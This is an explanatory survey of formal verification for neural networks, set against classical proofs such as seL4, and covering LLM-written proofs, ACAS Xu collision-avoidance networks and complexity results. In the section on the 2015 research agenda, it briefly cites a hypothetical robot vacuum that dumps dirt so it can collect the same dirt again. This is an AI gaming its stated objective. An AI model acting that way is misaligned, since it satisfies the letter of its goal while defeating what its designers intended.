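# Verifying neural networks and learning systems in unfamiliar settings: the state of research and the gap to classical verification

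## What verification means, and why learning systems strain it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification on every input or situation the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. The oldest branch, classical verification, deals with software and hardware that people design by hand. Since about 2010, researchers have also applied automated proof to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Proofs now exist for some complete pieces of system software, for small networks and for narrow properties of larger ones. Hardly any comparable proofs exist for general learning systems operating in surroundings their designers did not foresee, partly because such proofs take a lot of computation and partly because nobody knows how to specify what such a system should do or the surroundings it will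 operate in.

### Specifications

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He broke the routine into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one and combined the lemmas into a full proof, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and rules of inference for proofs of this kind.

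Specifications in Hoare's style have two parts. The precondition picks out the inputs that matter, and the postcondition is what must then be true of the output. For a neural network f, Albarghouthi writes

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

which reads: for any x that makes the precondition true, let r be f(x); then the postcondition is true. Take a function that adds 1 to its input, with the precondition x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition r ≤ 1. The specification fails, because x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1. An input like that, which meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition, is a counterexample. Loosen the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1 and the specification holds for infinitely many inputs, by one line of algebra.

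The most common specification for a network has the same form. Let c be a picture of a handwritten digit, made of 784 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1. The precondition covers every picture x that differs from c by at most 0.1 in each pixel, and the postcondition requires the network to give x and c the same label. This property, called local robustness, does not require the label to be correct. If c shows a 7, a network that labels c and every nearby picture as a 1 still satisfies it.

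### Proof, testing and approval

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and searches for a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports that a false property is proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) explain in *When to Trust AI* that people accept this because incomplete methods work with approximations of the network, which lets them handle larger networks. Unsoundness is the more serious defect, because an unsound verifier may report that a dangerous system is safe rather than leave the question open.

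Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. It can find a counterexample, but it can prove a property only by trying every input, which is infeasible for networks. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible digit pictures has nearly 1,900 digits. Random sampling helps, but it supports only a probabilistic claim about inputs that resemble the sample.

Regulatory approval is an authority's acceptance that a product meets its safety rules. The word "certification" is confusing here because it commonly means this approval, but papers such as Kwiatkowska and Zhang's also use it to mean mathematical proof. An authority can approve a product without any proof about its network, and does not have to approve the product if there is one.

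### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in verified networks is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants from examples. After training, the network is a fixed function whose weights and constants are all known.

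In principle that is all a proof needs. Tušil, in *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, draws attention to Hoare's opening observation that one can, in principle, find out every property of a program from its text by pure deduction. The weights of a network are its text. Two small networks in the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, show both how far this goes and where it becomes uncomfortable. They have the same structure, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes

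f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger, so f returns the larger of its two inputs. The second network is

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Bollig remarks that it is less clear what g computes, and lists three outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs make g look like a slightly inaccurate version of f, and a tester might well stop there, but the inputs (100, 0) give 107.9.

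Deduction finds the problem without luck. Each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), and for any fixed pattern of on and off the whole network collapses to a linear formula. If both inputs lie between 0 and 100, three patterns cover every case:

| Case | Formula for g | Largest gap between g and the larger input |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | 0.69 |
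| x₁ > x₂, second unit on | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 0.69 |
| x₁ > x₂, second unit off | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 7.90 |

Within each case the gap is linear, so it is largest at a corner of the region, and checking the corners is enough. This proves that g stays within 8 of the larger input on this range. The claim that it stays within 1 is false, with (100, 0) as a counterexample. But a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns to check, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that plain enumeration is practical only for very small networks.

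Setting size aside, a trained network lacks two things that a verifier of ordinary software can usually count on. The first is a stated purpose for each part. Turing knew what every instruction in the factorial routine was for, so he knew which lemma to prove about it. The units of f also have known purposes, but the units of g don't, and the most one can readily prove about any unit of g is that its value stays within some range. Katz and colleagues say that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible because people cannot make sense of their structure.

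Learning systems also lack a written rule for the right answer. The analysis of g used an existing one, the maximum of two numbers, but no such rule exists for recognising a cat or translating a sentence. Bollig points out that anyone who could write one down would probably not need the network. Albarghouthi therefore calls full functional correctness, the kind Turing proved, unrealistic for deep learning. Researchers instead prove partial properties, for example that small changes to a picture do not change its label, that a robot with an obstacle on its right does not turn right, or that a predicted pendulum never gains energy. Choosing these properties takes expertise in the application, and even an expert may miss cases. Albarghouthi and some others in the field hold that specification is harder than verification.

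### The first automated proof about a network

Analytical attempts to give guarantees for neural networks go back to the early 2000s, mostly for use in avionics. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), the first work to automate the task was Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicted the position of its tip along one axis. They trained it on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. Its typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory for such applications. They set out to prove that the prediction stays within ±0.35 metres for every permitted combination of angles.

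The units in this network used a smooth S-shaped activation function, which automatic solvers handle badly. Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the curve in a row of boxes, so that the simplified network outputs an interval certain to contain the real network's output. If every such interval lies within the limits, the real network is safe, which makes the method sound. If an interval extends beyond the limits, the tool runs the real network on the input that produced it. If the real output is also out of range, the property is false. Otherwise, the boxes were too coarse, and the tool makes them smaller and tries again.

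The intended property was false. After eight rounds and about two seconds, the tool found a real counterexample for ±0.35 metres, then others for ±0.45 and ±0.55. The first range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, nearly two thirds wider than the designers wanted. Neither the training data nor the average error had indicated this.

The network was tiny, with three units in its one hidden layer (the units between input and output), according to decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a commentary by the computer scientist Lindsey Kuper. Katz and colleagues give a figure of 10 to 20 units, but they are describing this work and a 2012 successor together. Kuper also doubted that the task needed a proof, since any output beyond the limit could simply be cut off, or even a network, since the position of the tip can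 be calculated from the joint angles with ordinary geometry.

### Three kinds of novelty

"Unfamiliar setting" can refer to three different situations, and the robot arm serves to separate them.

Suppose first that the arm encounters a combination of joint angles that was not among the 141 examples. Proof handles this kind of new input to a fixed network well, because the theorem for ±0.575 metres covers every permitted combination, whether or not anything like it occurred in training. But the theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside its precondition, and for pictures the precondition is usually narrow. For example, "within 0.1 of c in every pixel" excludes the same digit in another person's handwriting. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, and much of it falls outside any region that anyone has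 managed to specify.

Now suppose a technician changes the physical environment by fitting a longer gripper. The joint angles are ordinary, the weights have not changed and the theorem is still true, but the tip of the arm is no longer where the network predicts. Checking the network cannot reveal the fault, because the formula does not include the gripper's length. To cover such a change, a proof has to include a model of the arm as well as the network, and its reliability then depends on the accuracy of that model.

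Finally, suppose that the network retrains itself every night on the day's movements. Its weights change, so the theorem describes a network that is no longer in use. The designers can verify the network again after each update, or they can try to prove a property of the learning procedure that holds for any data it receives. Pulina and Tacchella took a step toward repeated verification with a tool that could add the false alarms to the training set, retrain the network and verify it again. This was quick because training took 0.64 seconds.

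These situations can occur together when a system keeps learning, and therefore changing, in a novel domain. In the strict sense, a novel domain is a setting whose relevant features were in neither the training data nor the environment model used for verification.

### The position in 2015

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave an influential account of why AI is harder to verify than other software. Perhaps the most salient difference, they wrote, is that the correctness of traditional software is defined against a fixed and known machine model, whereas AI systems, especially robots, operate in environments "at best partially known by the system designer".

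The contrast is one of degree, because proofs about ordinary programs also assume that the processor follows its manual. That assumption is more reliable than a model of traffic or weather, since engineers build processors to follow the manual. The contrast also does not apply to every question about a network. The statement that g stays within 8 of the larger input concerns only arithmetic, and its "machine model" is as fixed and known as any program's. The difficulty Russell and colleagues describe begins when the property is about the world, such as that the arm hits nobody or that two aircraft stay apart.

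They give such a theorem the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions may be false in the real world, as with the longer gripper. Or the requirements may be badly chosen, as when a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Proof can't prevent the second failure, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against.

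Russell and colleagues mention one way to handle an unknown environment, which is to verify only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This guarantee is weaker because the knowledge may be wrong. Designers who lack knowledge in advance also tend to let the system learn, which makes verification even harder. Statistical learning theory offers probabilistic bounds, but mostly for simplified settings. Russell and colleagues could cite only three works on verifying neural networks: the robot-arm paper, a 2006 book on verification and validation methods, and a 2010 volume on networks in high-assurance systems. They concluded that "much remains to be done" before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts. They also saw an obstacle for systems that rewrite themselves, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem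 implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system like it is accurate.

This was a judgement about the field in 2015, when the verified networks had a few dozen units at most. Proofs about far larger networks have since tested it, as have proofs that include a model of the physical surroundings. Even at the time, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, repeated the claim about machine models but added that software engineering standards might give more confidence in large AI systems than formal verification. It also said that proof might be the better method in the long run but still cost too much for the teams closest to building the most powerful systems.

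## The classical standard: the seL4 kernel and the machine-written proofs of 2026

The usual yardstick for classical verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA verified in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few basic jobs. It divides memory among programs, decides which runs next, passes messages between them and checks what each is allowed to do. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, which leaves 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel.

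In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as a high-level specification requires. To their knowledge, nobody had proved this property, called functional correctness, for a complete general-purpose kernel before. Albarghouthi considers this kind of result unrealistic for deep learning. It implies that the kernel never crashes, never uses an invalid pointer and never enters an infinite loop, and that no program can subvert it with malformed requests.

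The theorem holds whatever programs run on the kernel. Klein and colleagues modelled a user program as something that may make any change to the memory it can access, so the proof covers buggy and malicious programs, including ones written after 2009. It can cover unfamiliar programs because they reach the kernel through only a few channels, such as registers, memory and interrupts, and the model describes all of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways that surroundings can affect a robot or a car.

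### How the refinement proof works

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. They differ, for example, in how they describe scheduling, the choice of which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next.

| Description | Size | What it fixes about scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of logic | Run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
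| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of logic, generated from 5,700 lines of the programming language Haskell | Search the threads in order of priority, and take turns among equals |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same rule, with exact data layouts and pointers |

A detailed description refines an abstract one if the abstract one permits everything the detailed one can do. To prove this, Klein and colleagues treated each description as a machine that moves from state to state. They chose a relation R that pairs each state s of the detailed machine with states σ of the abstract machine, and then showed the following:

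if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the starting states are also related, the argument repeats for each move, so every run of the detailed machine has a matching abstract run. This technique is called forward simulation. Any Hoare-style property proved about the abstract machine then holds for the detailed one too. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, which together connect the C code to the abstract specification.

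In a simplified case, threads 1, 2 and 3 are ready to run. The abstract state contains only the set {1, 2, 3}. The C code keeps thread 1 in a high-priority list and the other two in a lower-priority list, and R requires the lists and the set to contain the same threads. The C code picks thread 1. The abstract machine may pick any of the three, so it can match this choice, and this step of the proof succeeds.

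If an earlier operation had deleted thread 1 but left its entry in the list, the C code would follow a pointer into memory that now holds something else, and no abstract move would match that. To exclude this case, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true as the kernel runs. Here the invariant is that every entry in every list points to a real thread. Every kernel operation has to preserve it, including those unrelated to scheduling.

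Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants like this one, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. Many of them are needed for deletion. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to the old contents, but searching all of memory would be slow. Instead, the kernel keeps its permissions in a family tree and checks only whether the block's permission has any children. This check is safe because of two invariants: every object in use has a permission pointing to it, and any permission for an object inside the block descends from the block's own permission. So if the block's permission has no children, nothing in the block is in use.

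Refinement also helps with later proofs, since researchers can reason about the short abstract specification instead of the C code. Klein (2012), in *L4.verified 3 years later*, lists the work that followed. It included integrity, meaning that a program cannot alter data it has no permission to write, and non-interference, meaning that isolated programs cannot pass information to each other. It also included verification of the binary, the machine code that the compiler produces, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

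### What the proof cost and what it assumes

The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and was written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. The proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. About nine of the 20 went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a second kernel of this kind would take only six.

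The effort exposed many bugs. The first refinement step led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix errors. Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in that code. The proof revealed 144 more. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero.

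Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work, and the amount depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it disturbs. One new system call, which bundled some existing calls, took a day to design and write and under a week to prove. Another feature, a single-use permission to answer a message, touched less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and took about a person-year. This suggests that re-verifying a learning system after retraining will be hard, because retraining a network tends to change all its weights at once.

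The 2009 theorem covers the kernel only down to its C source code. It assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, that the assembly code is correct and that 1,200 lines of start-up code initialise the machine properly. The team relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that keep the processor's caches consistent. The proof also applies to only one processor core. Klein and colleagues describe these gaps as a decision about resources rather than a limit of the method, and other groups had already verified a compiler and some assembly code separately.

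No proof can show that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is much easier to reason about than the C code and a third as long when both are written in the same notation. I think the scheduler shows that the cynic's objection has some merit.

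The abstract specification lets the kernel schedule the idle thread at any moment, so a kernel that never ran a program would satisfy that part of the specification. The executable specification rules this out by specifying the priority rule.

### Why the proof was possible

The team wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. They avoided several common features of C, such as pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers, because these make it hard to tell what a line of code can affect. They also ran the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off and had it check for them at a few chosen points. Otherwise, the proof would have had to cover an interruption between any two instructions. When a proof got stuck, the verifiers could ask the designers to change the code. The kernel was still fast. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-written assembly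 in a comparable kernel, although the team had not yet verified the optimised code behind the 224-cycle figure.

Every function also had a stated purpose, so the proof could be split by function, with a precondition and a postcondition for each. The split was imperfect because the invariants cover the whole kernel. Still, there was something definite to prove about each piece of code, which is not true of the units of a trained network.

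Finally, the team had a defined machine model. The C standard and the processor's manual specify what each statement does, and Klein and colleagues built their model of C up from memory, which they represented as a function from addresses to bytes. Where they could, they let the modelled hardware behave arbitrarily, so that the theorem would depend on fewer assumptions about it. Russell and colleagues contrasted this kind of fixed, known machine model with the partly known environments of AI systems.

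### Machine-written proofs

People wrote the seL4 proof by hand. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would make such proofs far cheaper. A model may produce nonsense, but a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, that used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

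Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications. A fuzzer tries as many inputs as time allows, whereas the theorem covers every input below 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into their code). Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof checker similar in role to Isabelle, and the work took a few weeks.

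According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

The proofs took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, but the property they establish is much weaker. A library that returned a wrong answer and then exited normally would satisfy it. The theorems for the 239 entry points also do not cover code that those entry points never reach. Claude proved a stronger result for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

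The proofs also depend on a model of the computer, which assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, with all its library code built into one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library, glibc. Some targets remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the theorem describes the repaired program and does not apply to the old version, which some people may still be running.

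Other groups soon addressed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about complete runs of an x86 program that uses glibc. The project had started only in mid-September. The x86 code is more difficult to verify. For example, comparing two strings takes 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V library and 316, including 45 jumps, in the glibc version for the chosen processor. The theorem assumes that specific processor and does not rule out a crash before the program's main function begins.

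Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind addressed stronger properties in *AlphaProof Code*. They used AI agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app, at the level of ARM machine code. The agents proved, for instance, forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and others searched for proofs on their own. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

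The seL4 code was designed with proof in mind, but libsignal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries were not. That condition now looks like a way to save human labour, so it matters less when machines write the proofs. The other two conditions still hold. All of these projects needed an exact machine model, and the ones that proved more than the absence of crashes also needed someone to state what the code should do.

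### The remaining cost of specifications

The libsignal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions, three times the length of seL4's C code. Lean, the proof checker, cannot check whether these say what was intended. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that such definitions are hard for people to check and that a mistake in any of them can undermine the proofs that depend on it. Keles notes that even seL4 had bugs despite extensive peer review. He wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that were verified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, likewise see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck.

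Python has a reference manual but no precise specification, so in practice "Python" means whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy the interpreter's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs and then prove theorems about the copy. By November the agents had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for crashes or corrupted memory. The theorems are proved for the copy, but the evidence that the copy matches CPython comes only from testing.

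### Software that runs neural networks

The same methods could in principle extend to the software and hardware that run AI, such as operating systems, compilers, numerical libraries and chips. RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving, examines how much of this is feasible. Such proofs would have practical value. For example, a kernel with proved integrity prevents any program from altering memory it has no permission to write, including a program that contains a neural network, however often the network is retrained.

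But proving this software correct does not show whether the network behaves well. The small network g from the previous section seems to return the larger of its two inputs but gives 107.9 for (100, 0). A fully verified program on a fully verified chip would also compute 107.9 every time, apart from rounding. The weights are input data for that program, and its specification covers how to multiply and add them, whatever their values.

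## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about the network, crashes in the simulated system

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, so a proof about that behaviour has to start from them. Some of the most studied networks in verification research come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on, and belongs to the ACAS X family. Large airliners already carry an older system, TCAS, which engineers developed after several mid-air collisions.

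### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The designers of ACAS X worked out the best advisory for a very large number of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. For ACAS Xu, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified onboard hardware. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space. In 2017, Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, used them to test their verifier, Reluplex.

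The system takes seven inputs. Five describe the encounter: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. The other two are the time τ until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advisory. Each combination of the nine τ settings and five possible previous advisories has its own network, for a total of 45. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

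Earlier evaluations of the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested inputs. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties to prove instead. The third, φ₃, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. In symbols:

{ 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 }

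y ← N(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int)

{ y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) }

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ close to π means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

### Splitting on the ReLUs

An exact verifier proves such a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. Once it has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the search reduces to checking whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution, which standard software can do quickly.

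A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to see this at work. (It has nothing to do with Bollig's two-input g.)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The precondition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition is g(x) ≤ 0.6. Two units give four patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Where it applies | Formula | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
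| on | on | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | nowhere: x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | – | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. For an ACAS Xu network, the same procedure would have to check 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex avoids most case splits by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear problems that starts from a guess and repairs violated conditions one at a time. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and allowed their values to temporarily violate the ReLU relation f = max(0, b). The verifier repairs these violations like any others, and splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing.

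On the small network g, the search for an x with an output of at least 0.6 would go roughly as follows. The verifier starts at x = 0, where the output is 0. To raise the output to 0.6, it sets f₁ to 0.6. Now f₁ no longer matches b₁, so the verifier moves x to 0.6 as well. But this makes b₂ equal to 0.1, so f₂ has to rise to 0.1 and the output falls back to 0.5. More repairs of this kind only push x upwards, so after a few rounds the verifier splits on the second ReLU. If that unit is on, x is at least 0.5, the first unit must be on too, and the output is exactly 0.5. If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and so is the output. Neither case reaches 0.6, so no such x exists.

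Reluplex saves computation because fixing one ReLU's state can determine the states of others. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest. Reluplex repaired each ReLU up to five times before splitting on it. It solved all eight simple test problems within a limit of four hours each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

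### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: for a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| φ₃: no "clear of conflict" for an oncoming intruder straight ahead | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours in total |
| φ₆: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
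| φ₇: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |
| φ₈: with large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to φ₈ revealed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table there. Simulations had also suggested this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Property φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification.

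Running times also depended heavily on how large a region the property covered. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five arbitrary input points for one network. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1. They could prove global robustness only for small networks, because the proof compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs.

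None of these results is quite a proof in the sense that the seL4 kernel's is. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The team measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, up to a total of six hours. For ACAS Xu the limit is 116 seconds. Reluplex's average time over the networks tested was longer than that for each of the nine properties it could settle. The two figures are not directly comparable, because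 one is a limit rather than a measured running time and ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 ran on graphics processors. Still, a two-minute limit would have made little sense in 2017, and much of the change comes from faster ways of bounding what each layer can output.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer, given the right hint, can check a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

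The claim is right, but the original proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange found and repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the hint, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they didn't show that those numbers could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off units, which is short and reduces the rest to a linear problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

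To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, both proofs translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", for example

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three parts, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. With n variables, the network computes

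N(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

Each bracket equals the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The terms in the second sum are never negative, and when all inputs are 0 or 1, a term is zero exactly when its clause is true. So the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. In the example, taking X₁ and X₂ as true and the others as false gives 4 × ½ − 0 = 2, which is n/2. With only X₁ true, the last clause fails and the output drops to 1. The property "the output stays below n/2" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

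The brackets fix the other gap, which is that linear conditions can keep an input between 0 and 1 but cannot limit it to those two values. Katz and colleagues had tried to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 with a different pair of ReLUs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that this pair excludes no value in the interval. If every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and counts as true, so every formula would have counted as solvable under the original construction.

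The network in the repaired proof has one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and constants take only three values. But these results concern the worst case. Networks in practice are not trained to encode logic puzzles, and Katz and colleagues correctly expected many practical problems to be easier.

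Because the problem is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every NP problem, but this does not establish how long the worst cases take. Researchers who wanted firmer lower bounds often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case on formulas with n variables. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs. If the hypothesis is true, the time needed to verify some networks therefore grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs (after a standard argument that keeps m in proportion to n).

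In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both refutations have versions in the proof checker Lean. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including those for networks, are no longer supported.

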